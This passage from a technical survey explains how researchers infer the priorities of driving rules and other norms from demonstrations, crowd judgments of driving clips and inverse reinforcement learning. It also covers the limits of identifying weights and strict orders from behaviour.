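with thresholds of 0.8944 and 1.8830. Need came first, but a difference in need was more likely than not to count only if it exceeded about 64 days ($0.8944 / 0.0139 \approx 64$). Below that, a large enough difference in benefit could tip the choice. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no difference in benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. That is slightly too strong, because benefit still has a tiny weight in $r_1$.

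The finding fits their account of American practice, in which the system offers organs according to how sick patients are, and clinicians can then turn down an offer to wait for a better match. The order of priorities LORI recovered therefore reflects this two-stage procedure and may not be the order any single doctor holds.

### Graphs of priorities from demonstrations

LORI and the greedy algorithm both need comparisons. In *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022) infer a partial order of STL tasks from demonstrations alone. In their earlier work, people had to supply this order by hand.

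The PeGLearn algorithm scores each demonstration on every task by its robustness, rescaled so that meters and miles per hour are comparable. It draws an arrow from each task to any task with a noticeably lower score and labels the arrow with the difference. It then averages the arrows over all the demonstrations and cancels arrows that point in opposite directions. A task's weight is the total number of tasks minus the number of tasks upstream of it. The algorithm uses these weights to rank the demonstrations and derive a reward for training a robot.

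Suppose one drive scores 0.8 for lane keeping, 0.5 for speed and 0.1 for following distance, and another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The arrows between lane keeping and speed nearly cancel, leaving a difference of 0.05. If the algorithm ignores differences below 0.1, those two tasks each get a weight of 3, and following distance gets a weight of 1.

The graph therefore shows which tasks the demonstrators performed best on average, which may not be the tasks they would put first in a conflict. A driver in slow traffic stays far below the speed limit whether or not she cares about it, so PeGLearn would rank the limit high either way. Puranic and colleagues even assume that at least one demonstration satisfies every task. I would not use a performance graph to predict which rule a driver will break.

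The method worked well for training robots. Puranic and colleagues gave it 30 demonstrations, half of them failures, of a mobile robot heading for a goal among obstacles. Robots trained on the resulting reward reached the goal in 79% or 90% of trials, depending on the training algorithm, compared with 81% and 93% for a reward designed by experts.

PeGLearn was also tested against the judgments of 146 people, who watched videos of simulated driving and ranked three rules by how the driver behaved. On average, its order differed from a participant's in almost half the positions (47.5%), compared with 66.0% for random orders and 72.4% for a method that combined two standard machine-learning techniques. The improvement over random orders shows that PeGLearn captured something that people see in a drive.

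The follow-up, *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023), moves further from strict priority. It uses the graph as feedback while the robot trains. The robot tries to raise its total score over all the tasks and to reduce the differences between the task scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 are then better than scores of 3, 0 and 1, and the ideal graph has no arrows. An agent with this goal spreads its shortfalls evenly, whereas a strict order would concentrate them on the least important task.

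### Drivers who respond to each other

So far, only the driver has been making choices. If a car is coming the other way, she can cross the line only if its driver slows down for her, which depends on that driver's priorities. She may wait behind the van because she cares a great deal about the line, or because she expects the other driver not to yield.

Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, model such situations as "games of ordered preference", in which each driver has their own strict order of goals. Let $z^i$ be driver $i$'s trajectory and $z^{-i}$ everyone else's. Start with the set $S^i_0$ of trajectories that are physically possible and avoid collisions. For each goal in turn, from the most important down, keep only the trajectories that do best on it:

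$$S^i_k(z^{-i}) = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{z^i \in S^i_{k-1}(z^{-i})} J^i_k(z^i, z^{-i})$$

where $J^i_k$ is the cost for driver $i$'s $k$-th goal. The drivers are in equilibrium if everyone's trajectory survives all the rounds, given what the others are doing. No one can then do better, by their own order, by changing course alone.

In one example, an ambulance comes up behind a car. The ambulance ranks reaching its destination above obeying the speed limit, and the car ranks them the other way around. In the solution, the ambulance slows down somewhat, and the car briefly breaks the speed limit to avoid being hit. An observer who watched only the car might conclude that it ranked the speed limit low, even though the limit was its top rule.

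Lee and colleagues tested their solver on 100 scenes with an ambulance and two cars, and it found a solution in 94. They compared it with versions that gave the three goals weights of 1, $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$. These weighted versions always produced an answer but, on average, left the ambulance further from its destination. Raising $\alpha$ did not reliably help, because very unequal weights made the problem numerically unstable.

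The original solver is slow. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (de las Heras Molins, Roy-Almonacid and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method in which drivers take turns planning their best response to the others' latest plans. For three vehicles with three levels of goals, one round took 0.32 seconds, compared with 2,676 seconds for the original method. The answer is approximate, and in some scenes the plans never converge, even with more rounds. When the same scene was solved with different priority orders, one car briefly left the road to avoid a collision under highway priorities, but stayed on the road to protect pedestrians under city priorities.

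In all this work, each driver's order of rules is known in advance. There appears to be no published method for the inverse problem of inferring all the drivers' orders at once from their behavior. Researchers have solved the corresponding problem for numerical objectives. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes the goal as finding payoffs under which the observed behavior is an equilibrium. *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (2022) explains that this is harder than inference about one agent because each guess about the objectives requires solving a whole game. Its example is a robot that works out where another robot is heading.

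Two newer methods also infer numerical values. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) searches for the cost weights that make expert trajectories most probable. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) estimates a range of plausible objectives, because a planner that uses only a single best guess can commit to unsafe actions.

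An observer of a small game could try every combination of the players' strict orders. Three drivers with three goals each have $6^3 = 216$ combinations. Solving the game once for each combination would take almost a week with the original solver and about 70 seconds with the approximate one.

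## Learning rule priorities from human judgments of driving clips

Researchers have tested most of the methods above on simulated demonstrators or a few volunteers. In the study by Karagulle and colleagues, eight people compared drives involving stops and crosswalks, but all the drives were lawful, so we can learn little from their judgments about which rule they would rather see a car break.

For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues, mostly from the self-driving company Motional, collected judgments of drives that do break rules. They built 92 traffic scenarios in a simulator and 576 drives through them, about six per scenario. The drives in a scenario differ only in the self-driving car's path, and other road users do not react to it. All the scenes take place in sunny weather on two small maps, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles.

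Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, watched videos of two drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable drive. To qualify, they needed more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and a good record on earlier tasks, and they had to pass a test made up of easy pairs. The 65 annotators made 40,560 judgments of 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

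Helou and colleagues also scored every drive on 14 rules. The average drive broke four of them, and only about 4% of drives broke none, so nearly every comparison was between two imperfect drives. Experts at the company had written a rulebook ranking these rules without seeing the judgments. It put avoiding collisions with pedestrians first and avoiding collisions with vehicles second. Lower down, it ranked driving on the correct side of the road above keeping clear of vehicles to the left and right, but it did not rank clearance on one side above clearance on the other.

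### Turning votes into labels

To test the rulebook, Helou and colleagues needed one correct answer for each pair. They got it from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each drive $i$ a quality score $s_i$ and assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring drive $i$ to drive $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

The fitted scores are those that make the actual votes most probable. In each pair, the drive with the higher score counts as better.

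The answer can differ from the majority vote on that pair, because each score depends on all the comparisons a drive appears in. Suppose ten people judge each pair of clips from the van street:

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| Waiting against crossing the line | 6 to 4 |
| Waiting against squeezing past | 5 to 5 |
| Crossing the line against squeezing past | 9 to 1 |

Crossing gets 13 votes in total, waiting 11 and squeezing past 6. When every pair has the same number of votes, the model ranks the clips by their totals, so crossing comes first. The fitted model gives a 43% chance that someone prefers waiting to crossing, although six of the ten people who compared the two preferred waiting.

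Each drive has a single score, so the labels within a scenario can never form a cycle, even if near-ties produce one in the votes. The labels also omit the size of the majority, so a pair that split 8 to 6 counts as much as one that split 14 to 0.

### How well the rulebook matched the crowd

Helou and colleagues compared the rulebook with several models trained on the labels. Logistic regression gives each rule a weight and uses the difference between the two drives' weighted sums of violation scores to estimate the probability that one drive is preferred. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the differences between the two drives' scores. A random forest combines many such trees by majority vote, and is usually more accurate than a single tree but hard to interpret. They tested the trained models only on scenarios not used in training.

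The rulebook picked the better drive in 78.9% of the pairs it could compare. It could not compare 118 pairs, mostly because one drive came too close to a vehicle on the left and the other to a vehicle on the right. When a small decision tree decided those pairs, the combination scored 78.4%. The table breaks the results down by the size of the majority.

| | Up to 60% | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% | Over 90% | All pairs |
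|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 180 | 146 | 325 | 268 | 763 | 1,682 |
| Random forest | 60.9% | 65.2% | 75.7% | 82.7% | 93.3% | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression | 54.3% | 65.3% | 70.6% | 80.8% | 90.4% | 79.1% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 57.4% | 66.2% | 72.4% | 75.4% | 86.8% | 78.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 56.5% | 65.1% | 72.2% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 76.4% |

The median annotator agreed with the labels 84.1% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated, because each annotator's votes helped set the labels. Still, 61% of the annotators beat the random forest on the pairs they had judged, and 76% beat the rulebook with its decision tree.

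The overall accuracy scores are too close to show whether people weigh rules or rank them. Logistic regression, which weighs rules, and the rulebook, which mostly ranks them, scored less than one point apart, and each score varied by more than two points between test runs.

The breakdown by size of majority is more informative. When annotators split almost evenly, no model could do much better than guessing. But the rulebook with its decision tree got 13% of the nearly unanimous pairs wrong, or about 100 pairs, twice as many as the random forest. Disagreement among annotators cannot explain those errors. Either the rulebook has some rules in the wrong order, or its rules do not measure what people care about, or people do not apply a strict order at all.

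### Where the crowd and the models disagreed

In one pair of drives, the car hits a pedestrian in one and a vehicle in the other. Of the 34 annotators who judged the pair, 29 preferred the drive that hit the vehicle. The rulebook also ranks that drive higher, because it gives avoiding pedestrian collisions the highest priority. Logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the drive that hit the pedestrian higher.

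About 14% of the pairs involved a collision, so the models were trained on many crashes. One possible cause is that the collision scores rise with the impact's severity. A weighted sum can then rate a hard crash into a car as worse than a lighter impact with a person, unless the weight on pedestrian collisions is very high. Helou and colleagues note that they could have made collisions count for more in training, but say that how best to build expert knowledge into such models is an open question.

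The labels may also be least reliable for collisions. Helou and colleagues say their videos did not always clearly show whether a collision had occurred, and that this made the judgments worse. The five annotators who preferred the drive that hit the pedestrian may not have seen the collision. The random forest has the highest accuracy in the table, but few people would want a car to use it, because accuracy counts preferring the drive that hit the pedestrian the same as a wrong guess about clearance.

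The rulebook failed on a pair where one drive passed much too close to a vehicle on its right and the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the drive that strayed, but the rulebook treats any time on the wrong side as worse than any lack of clearance. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a higher rule if it is smaller than some threshold learned from data, which is how the thresholds in LORI work. Weighting the rules instead of ranking them could also explain the annotators' preference.

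Helou and colleagues traced other mismatches to the rules themselves:

- All 14 annotators preferred a drive that passed fairly close to pedestrians on the sidewalk to one that changed lanes to give them more room. The rule seemed to demand too much clearance.
- In another pair, 33 of 34 preferred a drive that came closer to a pedestrian on the road but went much more slowly. The required clearance did not increase enough with speed.
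- A pair at a crosswalk split 13 to 7, and the rulebook had no rule about yielding to pedestrians there.

An algorithm that can only reorder the rules would have to treat the sidewalk judgments as evidence that clearance from pedestrians matters less than staying in lane. It would then apply that order even when pedestrians are in danger.

### Fitting the order to the judgments

Helou and colleagues did not learn the order of the rules from the judgments, although they expected that someone would. Chang and colleagues did so in *ScenicRules*, using the same dataset. Ordering 19 rules individually would be unwieldy, so they sorted them into seven groups and ordered the groups. They left out the progress and comfort groups because the dataset was not suited to testing them. The other five, from most to least important in their default order, were:

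1. safety-critical rules, such as those against collisions
2. road-compliance rules, about keeping to the structure of the road
3. safety-enhancing rules, which make traffic safer and smoother
4. social-interpretability rules, which make the car predictable to others
5. precautionary measures against risks that may arise later

This default order, which they chose without using the judgments, scored 80.9%. They then kept this order and tuned the thresholds in the rules, such as the required clearances, starting with the highest-priority rules. This raised the score to 81.8% on scenarios they had not used for tuning, within half a percentage point of the random forest.

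Next they fitted a separate order to each of the 92 scenarios. They kept the safety-critical group on top and used a greedy search for the rest:

1. Start with the default order and measure how often it agrees with the labels.
2. Try swapping every pair of groups, one pair at a time, and measure the agreement after each swap.
3. Keep the swap that helps most, and repeat until no swap helps.

The greedy search stopped within two rounds, and the resulting orders scored 85.97%, which matched the best score from trying every possible order. A version that swaps only neighboring groups scored 85.08%. Matching the exhaustive search is a modest test of the algorithm, because four movable groups have only 24 orders.

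Chang and colleagues conclude that human preferences depend on context. They may be right, but the 85.97% agreement is weak evidence, because they appear to have scored each order on the same judgments they used to choose it. The algorithm in their appendix returns the order it found to agree best with a given set of labels. They describe held-out judgments for tuning thresholds but not for this experiment. The percentage also corresponds to 1,446 of the full 1,682 pairs, which suggests that they scored the orders on the whole set.

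The default order gets 1,362 pairs right. The fitted orders get 84 more across the 92 scenarios, less than one per scenario. Some gain was almost guaranteed because the default is one of the 24 candidates. The best candidate can therefore never do worse than the default on the pairs used to select it, and it will sometimes do better by luck. Each scenario has only about 18 pairs, and they are not independent, since their labels all come from a single ranking of about six drives.

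A fairer test would set aside one drive in each scenario, fit the rule order to the pairs among the others, and then predict how the drive set aside compares with them. Even if these predictions were accurate, a car would have no order to use in a new scene, because there would be no human judgments to fit one to. Researchers would have to learn orders for types of scene, such as narrow streets with pedestrians, and test them on new scenes of the same type.

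Another problem appears in the order fitted to a scenario where several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default order favors changing lanes to give them room, but most annotators preferred that the car keep its course, so the search moved social interpretability above the safety-enhancing rules. Chang and colleagues suggest another explanation for this preference: the pedestrians caused the lack of clearance, and the annotators did not blame the car for it. If so, the clearance rule needs an exception for cases where other people move close to the car, and the default order can stay the same.

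### Rewording a rule

Chang and colleagues also tested three wording changes, one at a time, while keeping the default rule order. Two were to the vehicle-clearance rules and one was to the rule about the correct side of the road. In each comparison, they recorded which drive the rulebook ranked higher and which rule determined that ranking.

| Change in wording | Accuracy | Preferences that changed | Comparisons with a new deciding rule |
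|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | | |
| Vehicle clearance: add up all shortfalls instead of taking the worst | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Vehicle clearance: use the direction the car is facing, not its future path, to decide what is in front, left or right | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Correct side of the road: look only at the center of the car, not its whole body | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

The second change gave 251 comparisons (about 15%) a new deciding rule but changed only 23 preferences. So in at least 228 comparisons, the rulebook still ranked the same drive higher, but because of a different rule. On a bend, for example, a vehicle directly ahead of the car may be to the right of the path the car is about to take. Passing that vehicle too closely breaks the front-clearance rule under one wording and the right-clearance rule under the other.

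If an analyst infers priorities by counting how often each rule decides a comparison, the counts depend heavily on how the rules are worded, even though the wording barely affects the predictions. Two analysts could fit the same crowd's judgments equally well and disagree about which clearance rule people care about.

Judgments can sometimes help to choose between wordings of a rule, however. If the rule considers only the center of the car, the car can put almost half its width over the line without breaking the rule. The crowd's judgments fit better with a rule that counts any part of the car, since the rulebook gets 34 fewer pairs right with the center-only wording.

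### Newer judgments of reasonable rule-breaking

Many researchers now grade driving models with the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which combines nine sub-scores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \Big(\prod_{m \in P} s_m\Big) \cdot \frac{\sum_{m \in A} w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in A} w_m}$$

The set $P$ covers at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running traffic lights. A zero on any of these makes the whole score zero. The set $A$ covers lane keeping, progress, time to collision and two measures of comfort. These trade off against one another through fixed weights.

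In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the trained operators whose driving was recorded lost points mainly on progress and lane keeping. The lane-keeping score drops to zero if a car stays more than half a meter from the center of its lane for over two seconds, as it might when passing a stopped vehicle. They paired human paths with artificial ones that made the opposite trade-off. If the human had left the lane to keep moving, the artificial path stayed in lane and made less progress. If the human had stayed in lane, the artificial path left it and got further.

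The annotator preferred the human path in 608 of 663 such pairs, or 91.7%, whichever of the two rules it sacrificed. No fixed order of lane keeping and progress could produce that result, so these pairs are better evidence that priorities depend on context than the fitted orders in *ScenicRules* are. But the main author alone labeled the whole test set, and Song and colleagues did not measure whether anyone else would agree. The human paths may also have had an advantage, because the surrounding traffic in the recordings had reacted to the human driver and not to the alternative path.

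In another 503 pairs, the two paths differed only in progress, and the annotator preferred the slower human path in 304. EPDMS matched 41.4% of all the labels, which is worse than guessing, but Song and colleagues had picked scenes where they expected it to fail. They then trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to compare the paths. It reached 76.0% without being told which path was the human's. The labels favored the human path so heavily that always choosing it would have scored 78.2%.

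Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected judgments on a larger scale in *DriveJudge*. They searched recordings for moments when human drivers scored badly on the rules behind EPDMS, and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. They then cut the 10,732 labeled segments into 33,577 two-second clips. Annotators judged most of this driving reasonable, and only 15.3% of the clips counted as bad driving.

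Sun and colleagues used these answers to train a vision-language model to decide which rules apply in a scene. If annotators called a drive reasonable but it scored below a threshold on some rule, the method labels that rule irrelevant to the scene for training. The system then drops the irrelevant rules and combines the rest with fixed weights. If the system were trained on a clip of the driver crossing the line to pass the van, it would learn that lane keeping does not apply on that street, rather than that lane keeping matters less than the cyclist's safety.

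Both lessons explain why crossing was reasonable, but they make different predictions. If the lane rule does not apply, it doesn't matter how far the driver crosses the line or how long she stays over it. If the rule still applies but something more important overrides it, she should cross no more than she has to. An analyst could tell the two apart by asking people to compare a short crossing with a long one, but not by asking a yes-or-no question about a single clip.

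DriveJudge agreed with the labels on 82.8% of 862 pairs from Song and colleagues' test set, compared with 56.5% for EPDMS. Sun and colleagues had removed the other 304 pairs as ambiguous. These appear to be the 304 pairs in which the annotator preferred the slower human path, because a metric that always picks the human path scored 70.53% on the remaining pairs, or 608 of 862, and 608 is exactly the number of human wins in the pairs that traded lane keeping against progress. If so, the reduced test has no progress-only pairs in which caution was the better choice.

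For some datasets, annotators were given the priorities in advance. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how raters at the self-driving company Waymo scored three possible paths for each of a set of rare and difficult scenes. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more if several faults occur together. An analyst who fitted weights to these scores would mostly recover Waymo's instructions, under which an unsafe path loses as many points as an illegal one and twice as many as an inefficient one. Helou and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only which drive was more reasonable.

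Other datasets rely less on human annotators. Song and colleagues had a person check only the test set. For training, they assumed that the human path was better in every pair that traded lane keeping against progress, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest. On the test set, GPT-5 had matched the annotator on 82% of such pairs. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes VL-DPO, a method in which a vision-language model generates the preference pairs used to train a driving model. Priorities inferred from model-labeled pairs would reflect the labeling model, and would reflect people only to the extent that its labels match human judgments.

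### Learning rules from recorded driving

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns from how people drive instead of from what they say about driving. Many self-driving systems generate several possible paths and use a scoring rule to choose one. FLoRA learns that rule, as a temporal-logic formula, from nuPlan, a public dataset of human driving recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore.

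Xiong and colleagues supplied 63 conditions, such as approaching a stop sign, and 20 requirements on the car's path, such as comfortable acceleration. The algorithm learns which conditions trigger which requirements, whether each must hold always or eventually, and where to set the thresholds. Three of the rules it found were:

- Always stay in the drivable area.
- If the time to collision is always safe, always keep the acceleration comfortable: $G\,\mathit{SafeTTC} \rightarrow G\,\mathit{Comfortable}$.
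- If the car exceeds the speed limit, it must overtake at some point: $\neg\mathit{SpeedLimit} \rightarrow F\,\mathit{Overtaking}$.

The recordings contain only driving that Xiong and colleagues treat as correct, so a formula can fit every recording while ruling out nothing, as "the car is in its lane or it is not" does. To avoid such formulas, they tightened the thresholds a little at each training step and pushed the formula toward joining rules with "and" instead of "or". In a test on car-following scenes, the algorithm learned only trivial rules when either measure was left out.

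The learned rules worked slightly better than rules written by experts. In nuPlan's simulator, which grades driving from 0 to 1 on safety, compliance, progress and comfort, they scored 0.92 when other cars replayed their recorded movements and 0.93 when other cars reacted. The expert rules scored 0.90 and 0.91, and a neural network that scored paths without explicit rules got 0.79 and 0.81. The learned limits on comfortable acceleration were within about 11% of values from an earlier user study.

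However, FLoRA does not produce priorities. In the full test, it returned 124 unranked rules. It also does not weight the rules it joins with "and", so breaking a comfort rule counts as much as breaking a safety rule by the same margin.

The conditions partly substitute for priorities. The comfort rule lapses when a collision is close, which lets the car brake hard, much as if safety ranked above comfort. But the drivable-area rule has no exceptions, so the formula does not determine whether a car should drive onto the sidewalk when that is the only way to avoid a crash.

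The exceptions also depend on which recordings the algorithm learns from. In scenes where drivers rarely overtook, such as cars following one another, the learned speeding rule was sometimes just a speed limit with no exceptions. Treating all recorded driving as correct is riskiest when norms conflict, because drivers then break rules for both good and bad reasons. When Sun and colleagues' annotators reviewed clips of human driving that scored badly on at least one rule, they judged roughly one in seven unreasonable.

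## What behavior cannot reveal about priorities

Many of the errors in the driving studies came from small samples or careless judgments, and more data would reduce them. Other questions would stay open even if an observer watched a driver forever. Priorities are identifiable if, with unlimited data, no other priorities would explain the data equally well.

The overall size of the weights can never be identified from choices. Doubling every weight doubles the penalty for every option, so the same option still has the lowest penalty. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) therefore treats a set of weights as a direction. The size remains unidentifiable under the softened choice rule, even though a driver with larger weights makes fewer mistakes. That rule multiplies the weights by $\beta$, which measures how reliably she picks the option with the lowest penalty, so doubling her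 weights and halving her $\beta$ changes nothing. Her choices alone therefore can't show whether she cares intensely about the rules and chooses carelessly, or cares mildly and chooses carefully.

### A cone of weights

Each choice between two options gives an inequality that rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through the origin. The remaining weights form a cone, a region that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise describes the weights that make a whole policy optimal as a cone.

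On the van street, squeezing past would have violated A (the cyclist) by 0.9 meters, crossing violated B (the line) by 0.8, and waiting would have violated C (getting past the van) by 12. The driver crossed, which implies that $w_A \ge 0.89\,w_B$ and $w_C \ge 0.067\,w_B$. If a truck then blocks the oncoming lane and she waits instead of squeezing past, her second choice implies that $12\,w_C \le 0.9\,w_A$, or $w_C \le 0.075\,w_A$. The plot shows a slice through the cone with $w_B$ set to 1. The dots and # marks are the weights consistent with the first choice, and only the # marks are consistent with both.

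```
  wC
0.300 |        ...............................#
0.275 |        ............................####
0.250 |        .........................#######
0.225 |        .....................###########
0.200 |        ..................##############
0.175 |        ...............#################
0.150 |        ...........#####################
0.125 |        ........########################
0.100 |        .....###########################
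0.075 |        .###############################
0.050 |
0.025 |
0.000 +---------+---------+---------+---------+
      0         1         2         3         4  wA
```

The wedge of # marks widens without limit. At its tip, all three options have the same penalty. Everywhere inside it, crossing has the lowest penalty and squeezing past has the highest, so if the driver always picks the option with the lowest penalty, facing the same three options every day for ten years would not narrow the wedge.

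The driver's choices would reveal more about her priorities if she chose her preferred option less reliably. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that error-free pairwise judgments reveal only the order of the options, while judgments that follow the softened choice rule also reveal how far apart they are. If the driver crossed 70% of the time and waited the other 30%, and $\beta$ were 1, then waiting would be worse for her than crossing by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The paper warns that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, so if her mistakes followed some other pattern, the 0.85 would be meaningless.

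*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures the remaining ambiguity as the share of possible weights that satisfy every constraint. This share means little without the units used to measure violations, because it changes with them. If the three weights must add up to 1, about 51% of the possible weights fit the driver's first choice and 3.6% fit both choices. But if each violation is measured relative to its size on the van street, so that all three options score 1, the same choices leave 33% and then 17%.

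### Rules that never meet, and strict orders

Suppose the driver also follows the norm to answer when spoken to. If answering never gets in the way of A, B or C, its weight could be a thousand times larger or smaller without changing anything she does. Groups of norms raise the same problem. If her conversation norms conflict only with one another, and her driving norms do too, an observer can learn something about the ratios within each group. But the observer can multiply all the weights in one group by any positive constant and still fit every choice. Only a conflict between the groups, such as a passenger's question at a difficult junction, can link the two scales. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies a related problem, where a robot has much more evidence about some features of a task than about others.

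An observer who assumes a strict order can identify it from the driver's two choices, because only A, C, B of the six rankings of A, B and C fits both. From the same choices, an observer who assumes weights can only narrow them to the wedge. The strict order is a limit that the weights approach as $w_C$ grows without bound and $w_A$ grows faster still, so no point in the plot corresponds to it.

Even when the strict order of priorities is known, behavior doesn't fully determine what the lower priorities are. Shakerinava and colleagues restate Hausner's theorem that adding any multiple of a higher-priority value to a lower-priority one changes no preferences. For example, the driver's second priority might be keeping traffic moving, or a mixture of that and giving the cyclist extra room. Both lead to the same choices, because the second priority matters only when two options give the cyclist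 equal room, and the extra term is then the same for both options.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Ambiguity about the weights doesn't matter in a future conflict if all the weights that fit the observed choices pick the same option. For weighted sums, this happens exactly when the inequality for the new choice can be derived from the inequalities for the observed ones by multiplying them by positive numbers, adding them together, and using the fact that no weight is negative. For example, a driver who waited 12 meters short of clearing a van, rather than pass 0.9 meters too close to a cyclist, must also wait when waiting would leave her only 10 meters short and passing would be 1.2 meters too close.

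New severities and new combinations of violations are harder to predict. The table compares two sets of weights from inside the wedge, each listed in the order A, B, C.

| Options | Weights 2, 1, 0.1 | Weights 4, 1, 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| The original three | Crosses | Crosses |
| Original squeeze, or wait | Waits | Waits |
| Pass 0.3 m too close, or wait | **Passes** (0.6 against 1.2) | **Waits** (0.9 against 1.2) |
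| Pass 0.2 m too close and 0.4 m over the line, or wait | **Passes** (0.8 against 1.2) | **Waits** (0.9 against 1.2) |

A self-driving car with either set of weights would match everything the driver has done so far, so a designer who tested it only on her past conflicts would not detect the difference.

### What other environments add

Most identifiability theory deals with a harder problem, because the reward in inverse reinforcement learning can often be any number for each state and action, instead of a weighted sum of known violation scores. Behavior in one environment cannot identify such a reward exactly, which is the starting point of *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016).

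Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much is missing when the demonstrator follows a softened choice rule. Suppose the observer knows the demonstrator's policy $\pi$, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the probabilities $P$. The observer can then pick any numbers $v(s)$ for how good each state is from that point on, and exactly one reward fits both the policy and those numbers:

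$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $\lambda$ sets how random the demonstrator is. In a world with 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 100 remain free.

Behavior does not fully reveal priorities because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads. If a driver's discount factor is close to 1, adding a fixed fine for entering the oncoming lane and an equal refund for leaving it would barely change the driver's behavior. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to more general states and actions. It also leaves undetermined the rewards for anything that never happens under the demonstrator's policy.

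Cao and colleagues prove that if two demonstrators share a reward but have different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together can determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test that a computer can run on the two environments. Pairs of random environments passed the test in all 100 trials. A grid world of 100 cells also passed, both when the researchers varied how often moves went astray and when they varied only the discount factor.

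Observing one demonstrator with a deadline is sometimes enough to identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) studies which decision processes allow this, and Cao and colleagues generalize the result. With one step left, only the immediate reward and the known value of the final state affect behavior, so comparing late behavior with early behavior can separate immediate reward from future value. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the demonstrator can stay in the starting state and can also reach every other state from there with at least one step to spare. The method fails if the environment alternates between two groups of states, because adding a bonus to the reward in one group and offsetting it in the other would explain the same behavior.

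Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify a reward if part of the world changes regardless of what they do. For example, a reward for sunny weather never affects what a driver does, so nobody can detect it from the driving. Streets have many such features, but the resulting ambiguity is often harmless. In a grid world with random wind, the reward remained unidentifiable, but after four demonstrators in different wind conditions, further ones added no information. A reward that fit all four gave optimal behavior in wind conditions that none of them had faced. The general rule, which resembles the test for the cone, is that rewards learned in two environments are good enough for a third exactly when watching a demonstrator there would not narrow the possible rewards further.

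In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic about transfer from a single environment. They prove that if the model of the demonstrator is right, the learned reward gives optimal behavior in the environment where it was learned. But if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, or if the discount factor changes, rewards that fit the same behavior can differ as much as any two rewards can.

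The van street example illustrates this. Suppose the driver incurs a penalty of 1 for each second of waiting, and the cyclist has a one-in-ten chance of riding on. The driver would behave the same way if the penalty per second were 10 when the cyclist rode on and zero otherwise, since the average is still 1. If the chance rises to three in ten, the average penalty per second becomes 3 under the second reward but stays at 1 under the first.

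Writing norms down before weighing them has a real advantage, because a fixed list excludes rewards that nobody would write as norms, such as one that discourages holding up traffic by penalizing the moment the cyclist leaves. Rolland and colleagues show this benefit in a model of a company's investments. Observing two demonstrators there was not enough to identify an arbitrary reward, but it was enough to identify the reward exactly once the observer knew that it was a weighted sum of three given quantities. The observer must have the right list, though, and those demonstrators followed a softened choice rule, choosing better options more often but not always. When choices are perfectly reliable and the set of conflicts is finite, even the right list usually narrows the weights only to a cone, a range of weightings that all fit the observed choices.

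### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

Kasenberg and Scheutz used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives the vacuum robot's plan to warn the human and leave the broken glass forever a total penalty of about 104, against 200 for vacuuming. A factor of 0.999 raises the plan's penalty to about 1,004, so the robot should vacuum instead. An observer who sees the robot give the warning, and who knows every weight except the one on damage, will conclude that this weight is above 104 if they assume a factor of 0.99. If they assume 0.999, they will conclude that it is above 1,004, which excludes the true value of 200.

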